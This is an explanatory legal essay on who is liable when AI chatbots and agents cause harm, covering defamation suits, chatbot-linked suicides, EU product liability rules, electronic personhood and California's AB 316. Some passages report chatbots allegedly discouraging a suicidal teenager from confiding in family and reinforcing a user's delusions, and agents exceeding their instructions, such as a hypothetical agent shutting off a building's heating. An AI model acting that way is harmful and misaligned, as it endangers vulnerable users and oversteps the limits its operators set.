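When a developer doesn't have to report what its model did, the public may first learn of it from a lawsuit. The person suing has to rely on laws that judges and legislators made with human speakers in mind, and liability under many of those laws depends on what the speaker knew or meant.

In the United States, people who sue over a false and damaging statement about them (defamation) usually have to show that the publisher was at least negligent. A public figure, such as a politician or a well-known broadcaster, has to prove *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It doesn't require spite. The Supreme Court imposed this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) so that people could criticise officials without fearing ruin over an honest mistake.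 Fraud and most serious crimes also depend on someone's state of mind.

A developer can argue that nobody at the company knew about or intended a chatbot's output, because the software only predicts text. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed in a Georgia defamation case, OpenAI described a model that generates text "by predicting what words will come next". It argued that no employee had seen the disputed output before the user did, and that anyone suing over a computer's output was "highly unlikely" ever to prove actual malice. OpenAI's defence used much the same description of language models that critics had meant as a warning when they coined the phrase "stochastic parrot".

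The defence would be weaker under a law that ignores intentions. In 1908 an English newspaper, the *Sunday Chronicle*, ran a comic sketch about a churchwarden, Artemus Jones, who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said it had invented him. A real barrister of that name sued and won £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award because the writer's intention made no difference.

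### Risky agents without intentions

Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin, want American law to move in a similar direction for AI. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) compares an AI program to an agent that acts on someone's behalf and can cause harm, but intends nothing. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by replacing an employee with a program.

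They propose two remedies that courts already use for people and corporations, neither of which would make the program itself a defendant. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it could ignore intentions and ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed the program took reasonable care. If a human doing the same job would owe more than reasonable care, as a trustee does, the company using the program would owe that higher duty too.

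Ayres and Balkin argue that the law makes liability depend on what people actually thought mainly to protect their liberty. Someone who fears a lawsuit may keep quiet about a true scandal. A program has no such fear, but the company that runs it does. A developer facing suits over false statements about senators could make its chatbot refuse all questions about senators. They answer that the public's interest in hearing speech has never protected a human who defames someone with actual malice. This is true, but the actual malice rule itself protects careless speakers partly for the public's benefit. Lower courts also can't drop the rule for chatbots on their own, because it comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution.

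The proposal depends less on a theory of machine minds than its title suggests. A developer could fail to take reasonable care whether or not its model had intentions. But Ayres and Balkin do rely on how language models work when they compare a model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. A journalist should research a story before publishing it, they write, whereas a model only predicts text in response to a prompt. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and one that finds a court record and misreports it looks more like the journalist. In either case, a judge would have to decide which precautions the developer should have taken.

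### One invented conviction

Ayres and Balkin give the example of person A, who asks a language model to list person B's crimes and receives a list of crimes that never happened. Suppose A is a landlord and B has applied for a flat. The list includes a 2019 fraud conviction, and A lets the flat to someone else.

B is a private person and so has to prove negligence. No reporter or editor was involved, so B's lawyer has to look for carelessness in the chatbot's design. Suppose the developer could have discovered that one in every 200 answers about a person's criminal record contained an invented conviction, and that making the model check court records first would have cut this to one in 5,000. With 100,000 such answers a year, the check would reduce the number of false accusations from 500 to 20. A developer that skipped a cheap check would probably be liable under Ayres and Balkin's test.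 Warning users that the chatbot makes mistakes would not protect the developer, because in product law a warning does not excuse careless design.

But if the developer had added the check and B was one of the remaining 20, B would suffer the same damage without anyone having been careless. The developer would then have to pay B only under strict liability.

The landlord, A, could also be liable for forwarding the answer to other landlords. According to Ayres and Balkin, anyone who knows that chatbot output can be fabricated should verify an accusation before spreading it. If A had set out to produce damaging claims about a public figure, whether true or not, Ayres and Balkin would treat that as actual malice.

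B could prove some of this without access to the developer's files, by asking the chatbot about a thousand people with clean records and counting how many it says were convicted of a crime. B would find it much harder to show that a better design was available, because the company holds the results of its own experiments.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The Georgia case began on May 3, 2023, when Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a new lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but when he entered the link again, it summarized an imaginary lawsuit in which the foundation accused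 the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money.

Walters had never managed the foundation's finances. Riehl knew him and confirmed within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The next day both men typed in the same prompts and could not reproduce the error. Walters sued anyway, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three independent grounds, one of which covered both standards of fault.

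| Ground | What the judge decided | Did claims about how the model works matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact | Yes. This version could not use the internet, and its training data ended before the lawsuit |
| Fault: negligence | Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently | Somewhat. OpenAI's expert testified that all such models make these errors and that OpenAI led the industry in reducing them |
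| Fault: actual malice | Nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing that this output would probably be false | A little. The evidence mostly concerned OpenAI's staff and their precautions |
| Damages | Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm, and he had never asked for a retraction | No |

OpenAI had hoped for a broader ruling on the first ground. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company suggested that "probabilistic" outputs can never really be statements of fact. If Cason had accepted that, no chatbot could ever defame anyone. She relied instead on what Riehl knew. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and OpenAI had warned him repeatedly. Thyagarajan's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that one warning mentioned the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". The way the model works therefore mattered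 because OpenAI had told him about it.

On negligence, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others", according to the ABA Journal. Cason replied that under such a rule a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all", however careful it was. She applied the usual test for publishers, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) describes as how a reasonable publisher with the profession's typical skill and experience would act. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets this standard, while smaller companies might fail to meet it. Ayres and Balkin's test would avoid some of this difficulty, because it would let a court find that a whole industry had neglected a reasonable precaution.

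The ruling is a poor guide to stronger cases because Walters had no expert of his own and no losses, and the person who read the accusation didn't believe it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, also doubts that disclaimers will keep protecting developers. As chatbots become more accurate, people trust them more, and it gets harder to argue that no reasonable user would believe them. A developer that halves its error rate may therefore face fewer lawsuits but be more likely to lose each one. Tedone adds that someone in Walters's position would also struggle in England, where claimants have to show serious harm to their reputation.

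### Suits against Google and Meta

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 after its chatbot said he had taken part in the January 6, 2021, riot at the US Capitol. They settled after about four months, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. Haynes Boone also reports that a similar suit against Microsoft went to private arbitration.

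Starbuck then sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements from its AI products, including invented accusations of rape and a nonexistent criminal record. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, found *Walters* of little help because Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, while Google sought dismissal before that. At that early stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's allegations if they are conceivable. Adams also noted that Delaware, unlike Georgia, does not require a reader to have believed the statement.

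In one of those allegations, Starbuck asserts that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes this as a chatbot that allegedly "rats out its maker". Google objected that Starbuck could not call its AI a habitual liar and then rely on its word. Adams called the theory sensational but, without evidence, would not rule out that the AI "can review and understand its own programming and design".

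The supposed confession is very weak evidence. The model invented a restraining order, so it could also have invented the number of users, and the medical experiments showed that language models often misreport what influenced their answers. Both sides could test the claim of bias more directly by asking the model the same questions about hundreds of activists with different politics and checking whether the false accusations fall mainly on one political side. They could then search Google's instructions and training records for a reason.

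Starbuck's better argument is about what people at Google knew, so it does not depend on the machine's mind. He says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and that Google's legal department received two written notices before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the staff responsible knew that the AI was inventing crimes about him and did nothing, a jury could find that they had published false statements knowingly or recklessly. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, drew the same distinction when Starbuck sued. It rejected the idea that the chatbot's statements were admissions but took the notices seriously.

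The notices would have to be specific, though, since a chatbot can invent a different crime in each answer. Google might know that its AI had falsely accused Starbuck of assault without knowing that it would next accuse him of shooting someone. Courts have not decided whether knowing about a pattern of false accusations is enough.

James Keene's suit against Google raises the same question about repetition. Keene, whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murder. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go ahead in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that the false statements continued until late that month, long after he had complained. The summaries had probably confused him with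 Larry Hall, the prisoner he befriended for the FBI in the story. A developer can foresee and test for mix-ups between people who appear in the same articles, so this kind of error is easier to call negligent than a wholly random one.

In the United States, Google also can't rely on the protection it has for ordinary search results. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for what other people write. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 does not cover text that a company's own AI generates.

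### Careless speech and duties of truth

Many chatbot errors defame nobody. A model may oversimplify a historical dispute, cite the wrong article or present one school of thought as settled fact. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call this "careless speech". They borrow from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word "bullshit" for talk meant to persuade, without concern for whether it is true. Wachter and colleagues think subtle errors do more damage than obvious inventions, because both experts and laypeople may miss them. Over time such errors could make public knowledge less accurate and more uniform.

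Individuals are unlikely to sue over a language model's careless errors, since each one does very little harm. Wachter and colleagues looked for a duty to tell the truth in European law and found only limited ones, mostly for particular professions and public bodies. They propose a new duty for companies that provide language models to reduce careless speech, using open and democratic processes to bring their models closer to the truth.

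OpenAI's lawyers described next-word prediction to show that the company could not have known about an error, while Wachter and colleagues describe it to show that the company chose a design in which true answers are "an accident of probability". That phrase no longer fits every use of these models. Developers now train them on problems with checkable answers, and the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude's help was not true by accident. But the proposed duty doesn't depend on the phrase, because a regulator could measure how often a model's answers are wrong or unsupported by its sources, however the model produced them.

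A duty of truth is harder to defend where people disagree about what is true. Someone has to choose the answers that a chatbot's output is judged against, and a government could use that power against its critics. Public consultation reduces this risk but does not remove it. The duty would be safer if it covered only things people can check, such as whether a cited article exists.

Wachter and colleagues think the most promising part of existing law is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete. When people typed a businessman's name, the software suggested adding the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". A lower court had reasoned that the suggestions only showed what other people had searched for. The Federal Court held that they also conveyed a statement about the man, and that Google had to act once someone notified it of a violation.

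In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable after its AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app in which language models play characters. He became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he killed himself shortly after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company.

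Garcia's main claims were negligence, defective design and failure to warn, none of which required her to prove that a chatbot wanted to hurt her son. She alleged, among other things, that the app did too little to check users' ages and that its designers had made the characters seem like real people.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the case. Courts had rejected similar suits over songs and games, and the company said that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech.

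This remark comes close to the stochastic parrot argument, and it helped keep a company in court. It is also a risky basis for liability, because if a chatbot's output were never speech, the First Amendment might not stop a state from banning chatbots that criticise the governor. Readers can have an interest in a text whether or not its author has a mind. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, supported the company's attempt to appeal and stressed that constitutional protection should apply whatever means people use for expression.

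Garcia's case didn't need such a broad claim. Even protected speech can lead to liability, as successful defamation suits show, and a missing age check is not speech. Conway took this narrower approach in her other main ruling, treating the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design but not for those about the ideas its characters expressed.

A lack of age checks is easy to classify as a design flaw because it doesn't depend on what the characters write. A character that declares its love to a child is harder to classify, because its words are expression but also result from decisions about training, instructions and filters. A court could ask whether the company could have made the app safer for children without suppressing a particular opinion. By that test, preventing sexual conversations with 14-year-olds looks like a design question.

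No jury or appeal court considered any of this. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, without disclosing the terms. The company had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Conway's order remains one trial judge's preliminary view, though lawyers in later cases can use it as a model.

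### Suicides and violence linked to ChatGPT

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations. OpenAI replied that he had violated its terms by bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

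A company's software can flag a danger without any employee reading the message, a problem that doesn't arise with human speakers. Under a law that requires knowledge, OpenAI could argue that nobody knew. Negligence requires only that the company *should* have known, and a company whose software flagged a danger will struggle to explain why it didn't act. This could discourage companies from monitoring for danger at all, unless courts also treat a failure to monitor as negligent.

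Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides and the others over delusions and breakdowns. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. Like the couple in Key Largo, Adams had not chosen the product or agreed to its terms, so the argument that the user misused it is weaker against her estate.

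In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June because of conversations about violence, but decided not to alert the police. Families of the victims have sued. Their case depends much less on what a language model can know, because employees had discussed the account. The parties dispute whether the company had a duty to warn strangers and whether a warning would have prevented the attack.

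OpenAI will find it hard to call such conversations unforeseeable. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. It had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

The same figure makes it harder to prove what caused a particular death. Among 1.2 million people in such distress, some will die whatever a chatbot answers, and some will live because it told them to call for help. A family has to show that a safer design would probably have prevented the death. The saved conversation is better evidence than most families have had after a suicide. Experts could also rerun parts of it with stronger safeguards to see what the chatbot would have answered, though they can't test how the person would have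 reacted.

### If the chatbot were a person

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting that had killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. The accused gunman had asked ChatGPT about weapons and when the campus was busy. Uthmeier said that if a person had been on the other end of the conversation, prosecutors would be charging that person with murder. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given factual information available from public sources and had not encouraged a crime. By September, Florida had also filed a civil suit against the company.

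Uthmeier's comparison leaves out intent, which is the hardest part. Florida law punishes anyone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it, but only if they intended the crime to take place. A librarian who tells a stranger when the student union is busiest is not a murderer, but might be if the stranger had described the plan first. The comparison was supposed to avoid the question of what ChatGPT understood and wanted, but a prosecutor would have to answer it to decide which of these cases ChatGPT resembles.

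Prosecutors could instead investigate the people at OpenAI. American companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit at work, so evidence that staff knew ChatGPT was helping to plan attacks and ignored it would be very important. Without such evidence, the state could charge only crimes based on extreme carelessness. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to replace intention with reasonable care seems better suited to damages than to murder charges, since criminal law reserves its harshest penalties for people who meant harm or knew they were risking it.

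### Europe's revised product liability rules

A revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the EU market from December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that standalone software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Free and open-source software is excluded if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness or intent.

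A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the effects of a product's ability to keep learning. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by their later updates or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety. If an update changes an AI system substantially, the changed system counts as newly marketed, so older chatbots will soon come under the new rules.

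Suppose the parents of a European teenager sue over a chatbot like the one in *Garcia*. If they show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The company may instead hand over thousands of pages that the parents' experts can't interpret. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the parents show that what they can't fully prove is at least likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

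The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, along with causal links that a victim could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. A system's opacity therefore puts its maker at a disadvantage. Under the American exemption for medical software, a maker also gains by helping doctors review the basis for the software's advice, but a persuasive explanation may be enough there. In a European liability case, the company would have to show that its product was not defective or did not cause the harm.

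The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover harm to reputation, so neither Walters nor Starbuck could have used it. It also doesn't help people whose only harm is discrimination or financial loss.

The directive also excludes information, as distinct from software. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a painful reaction, but the Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker would cite that case. The user could answer that a newspaper only carries advice, whereas the software generates it, so a tendency to give dangerous advice is a defect in the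 software. Courts have yet to decide the question, but the user's argument is better, because otherwise the directive would cover a chatbot that deletes someone's files but not one that recommends a fatal dose.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have filled some of these gaps. If a victim proved that a company was at fault, courts would in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output or its failure to produce one. Wachter and colleagues examined both directives as possible sources of a duty of truth. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the AI proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault still depend on national law.

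### Whether strict liability deters useful systems

Cason's worry in *Walters* applies more strongly to strict liability. If developers must pay for every harmful error, however careful they are, some may withdraw useful products or restrict what they do. A chatbot's maker pays when a conversation ends in a death but earns nothing extra when one prevents a death. The cheapest response might be to end every conversation that mentions suicide, which would abandon many people who had nobody else to talk to. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) predicts a milder reaction to the Munich ruling, with AI search tools no longer naming businesses whose details are ambiguous.

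The first reply is that product liability is narrower than the objection assumes. A chatbot is not defective merely because someone was harmed after using it. The European directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. A chatbot that abandoned suicidal users might also be defective for that reason.

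Supporters of strict liability also point out that somebody always bears the cost of an error. A company with hundreds of millions of users can insure against errors and spread the cost among those users through its prices, while a family can't. Only the company can change the design. If a product is profitable only because strangers pay for the injuries it causes, deterring it may be the right result.

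This reply works best for physical harm. False statements are different because listeners benefit from answers that a company worried about liability would withhold, and a refusal leaves no injured person to sue. There is therefore a good case for treating defamation under a rule like Ayres and Balkin's, which requires reasonable precautions and prompt correction after a complaint, even though it would leave B in the earlier example without compensation.

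Evidence from medicine suggests that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that American states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals later produced fewer patents for medical devices, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment. In a later study, they found that patenting of new implants fell sharply after lawsuits around 1990 frightened the companies that supplied the plastics, though the suppliers' own research did not decline. Congress responded in 1998 by protecting most suppliers of implant materials from liability.

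Companies that build chatbots on another firm's model are in a similar position to the implant makers. They could lose access to the model if its developer feared being sued over everything its customers built. Exempting developers from liability, as Congress did for the plastics suppliers, would prevent that. But a plastics company had little control over an implant's design, whereas a model's developer may be the only company that can correct a chatbot's faults. The exemption would remove one of the developer's main reasons to correct them.

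## AI agents: legal personality and the defence that the machine acted alone

A chatbot does harm through what people read, but an AI agent also takes actions, such as sending emails, running code or spending money, without a person approving each step. Agents are usually built on language models. If an agent does something its owner never asked for, the owner may want to blame the agent alone. But a victim could recover money from the agent itself only if it had *legal personality*, meaning it could hold rights and duties and be sued in its own name. People and companies have this status, but software does not.

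### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. Parliament thought existing law worked if a victim could trace the damage to a person who could have foreseen and prevented it. But a robot that learned from its own experience might do things nobody had foreseen, leaving the victim with no one to sue.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) listed options for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register of robots. Parliament also suggested that "in the long run" the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

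Parliament described robots' autonomy as "purely technological", without claiming that they had minds, and wrote that for the time being responsibility had to lie with a human. Its definition of a smart robot required some physical body, so it would have excluded most of today's AI agents, which are only software.

A robot has no money unless someone provides it. According to Fortune (2016), an earlier draft would have linked each registered robot to a fund that covered its liabilities. Makers, owners or users would have paid into the fund, so people would still have borne the cost. The ROSE project (2016), a Finnish research group, pointed out that strict liability, insurance, funds and registration numbers all work without the category of an electronic person, as they do for cars.

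### The open letter of 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, organised an open letter to the Commission against the idea in spring 2018. The letter had 156 signatories according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), and 257 by June according to RENFORCE Blog (2018). Euronews (2018) reported that the signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

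Parliament had assumed that self-learning robots would make it impossible to prove who was liable. One of the signatories' objections, according to Gizmodo, was that this assumption overrated what even the best robots could do, showed only a shallow grasp of unpredictability, and owed too much to science fiction.

The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reports that they also feared liability would move from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who did not sign, told Gizmodo that the status would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She added that cats also make autonomous decisions, but nobody holds them legally responsible.

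The argument that robots are too simple to be electronic persons is weaker now, and anyone who relied on it alone would have to reconsider. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. An agent working on a task of that length makes many decisions that nobody reviews.

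The argument about who should pay for an agent's mistakes doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. A company that sells a highly capable agent still chooses how to train it, collects the revenue and can change the design. If the agent paid for its own mistakes out of a small fund, the company would have less reason to prevent them, and this problem would grow as agents took on more work.

The signatories also argued that neither existing kind of legal person was a suitable model for robots. They said that treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, and that a company needs people "to represent and direct it", which a robot doesn't have. The objection about companies is weaker than it looks, because a law could require every electronic person to have a human owner, as some American scholars now propose.

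The European Parliament changed its position in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). It now considered legal personality unnecessary, because harm from AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". Parliament accepted that tracing a particular action to a particular human decision might be impossible, so it proposed making whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk liable for it. Its draft law also barred operators from escaping liability by blaming their system's "autonomous operation". The Commission never proposed that law, but California later passed a similar rule.

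### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested buying a ticket and applying for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada did not allow this and refused the refund. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims.

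Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity claim was therefore Rivers's interpretation of a vague argument, though people often repeat it as the airline's own words.

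In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, Air Canada had to pay about $650 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

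Air Canada's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. Employers are generally liable for careless mistakes that employees make in the course of their work, so Air Canada would have owed Moffatt the same amount if a human clerk had given him the same advice.

Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers could decide the case without knowing whether the chatbot ran on a language model or a script. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools, and on these facts the step was very small. The case is also weak authority. Tribunal decisions don't bind courts, and in an email discussion collected as Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called this one low-level and its analysis rather superficial.

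An American case shows that a company may not escape a lawsuit by arguing that its software is only a tool. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, for discrimination. Workday replied that it was not his employer and only supplied a tool. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because Mobley had alleged that the software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote: it recommended some candidates and rejected others. Under this theory the legal agent was Workday, not its software, so the software's alleged independence was a reason to hold the company liable rather than a defence.

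### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect in January 2026. If someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed them, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law takes away an excuse but does not make anyone liable. The injured person still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for the claim. It also preserves other defences, which matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a landlord uses an agent to run a building's heating, the agent turns it off during a cold week to save money, and a tenant becomes ill. The landlord cannot plead that the agent decided this alone, but could still argue that:

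- the tenant was ill before the heating went off (causation);
- no reasonable landlord could have foreseen that the agent would do this (foreseeability);
- the agent's developer shipped an update that ignored the minimum temperature (the fault of someone else);
- the tenant sued too late (another affirmative defence).

The law forbids the defence that "the agent acted on its own", but a defendant may describe the same event by saying that "nobody could have predicted what the agent would do". Courts will have to stop defendants from using this argument about foreseeability to bring back the banned defence.

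*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) draws on negligence cases from several countries to offer an answer to the defence that the machine acted alone. A defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Many published incidents involve agents exceeding their instructions, so anyone who deploys one should expect that it might. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. A landlord who lets an agent control the heating, for example, can foresee a cold flat without predicting that the agent will turn the heating off on a particular night. The argument is weaker if an agent causes a kind of harm unrelated to its job.

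AB 316 also affects how juries divide fault. Californian juries assign fault by percentage, and each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury could assign 40% of the fault to an AI agent, the plaintiff would lose 40% of those damages, because the agent has no money. By ruling out the defence that the AI acted alone, AB 316 should keep all the fault among people and companies.

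AB 316 defines AI as a system that can "infer" how to generate outputs, much as the EU's AI Act does. The word should cause little trouble here, because a defendant could avoid AB 316 by showing that its software does not infer, but would then find it hard to claim that the software had acted on its own.

Blycha and colleagues also report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about safety. It is less clear whether AB 316 applies to a suit on behalf of the public, because the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff". But the state blames OpenAI's own decisions, so arguing that the models acted independently would not answer the accusation.

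### State laws against AI personhood

Other states have legislated about what an AI system is. Most of their laws are very short.

| Law or bill | What it provides about AI's status | What it does to liability |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho House Bill 720 (2022) | AI may not receive personhood, and neither may animals, objects or parts of the environment | Nothing directly |
| North Dakota House Bill 1361 (2023) | The legal definition of "person" excludes AI | Nothing directly |
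| Utah House Bill 249 (2024) | Government bodies may not grant or recognise AI personhood | Nothing directly |
| Utah Senate Bill 149 (2024) | Nothing | Under the consumer laws it covers, a business can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or did the act |
| Missouri House Bill 1462 (proposed 2025) | AI is non-sentient and cannot be a person | Makes owners and users responsible for harm, and developers for defects |
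| Ohio House Bill 469 (proposed 2025) | The same, and AI may not marry, own property or manage a company | The same |
| Oklahoma House Bill 3546 (proposed for 2026) | AI may not receive personhood | Nothing directly |

Utah's House Bill 249 and the laws in Idaho and North Dakota don't change who can be sued. Nobody could sue an AI system in those states before, so people and companies remain the only possible defendants. A company there could still argue that its agent's behaviour was unforeseeable, because that argument doesn't depend on whether the agent is a person. Utah's Senate Bill 149 does more for consumers by ruling out a particular defence, without classifying AI.

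Ohio's bill declares AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law, but its liability rules would work equally well without that declaration. Legal personality does not depend on sentience, since companies have it and dogs, which feel pain, do not. Ohio already makes a dog's owner pay for most injuries the dog causes, whether or not the owner was careless. The state could likewise make an AI system's owner pay for the damage it causes, even if a scientist proved that the system was sentient. The declaration could matter, however, in a dispute over whether people owe anything to AI systems.

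Agreeing that humans must answer for AI leaves open which humans, so the Ohio bill's allocation of liability deserves more attention than its view of machine minds. The bill would hold the owner or user responsible for harm even when someone misused the system, while a developer would be liable mainly if the victim could prove a defect. This could disadvantage a small business that buys an agent from a large company.

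A ban on personhood also doesn't stop software from running a company that is already a legal person. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American business law allows a program to control a limited liability company through the company's operating agreement. Idaho's one-sentence law probably wouldn't prevent this, but Ohio's bill would, because it bars AI systems from acting as company directors, officers or managers.

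### Regulating the code around the model

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether it helps to describe an agent as something that wants, plans and decides.

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) reviewed eleven official and corporate descriptions of AI agents and found that many used words for human thought. A European Commission report credited agents with "judgment calls", and guidance from New South Wales described them as learning and remembering. Osmond and Jego argue that such wording creates "a regulatory object that does not exist", a machine that deliberates and forms intentions.

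An AI agent runs in a loop. A language model produces text, and an ordinary program reads part of that text as a command, such as a database search. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until it meets a stopping condition. What officials call memory is usually stored text that the program puts back into the input, while the model itself stays unchanged.

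On this account, regulators should look at what the developer can set and an auditor can inspect, including the model's instructions, the tools it may use, the data it may read and the *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what its commands can reach. Even a small, old model is dangerous if it can alter a bank's database, whereas a large model with no tools can only write.

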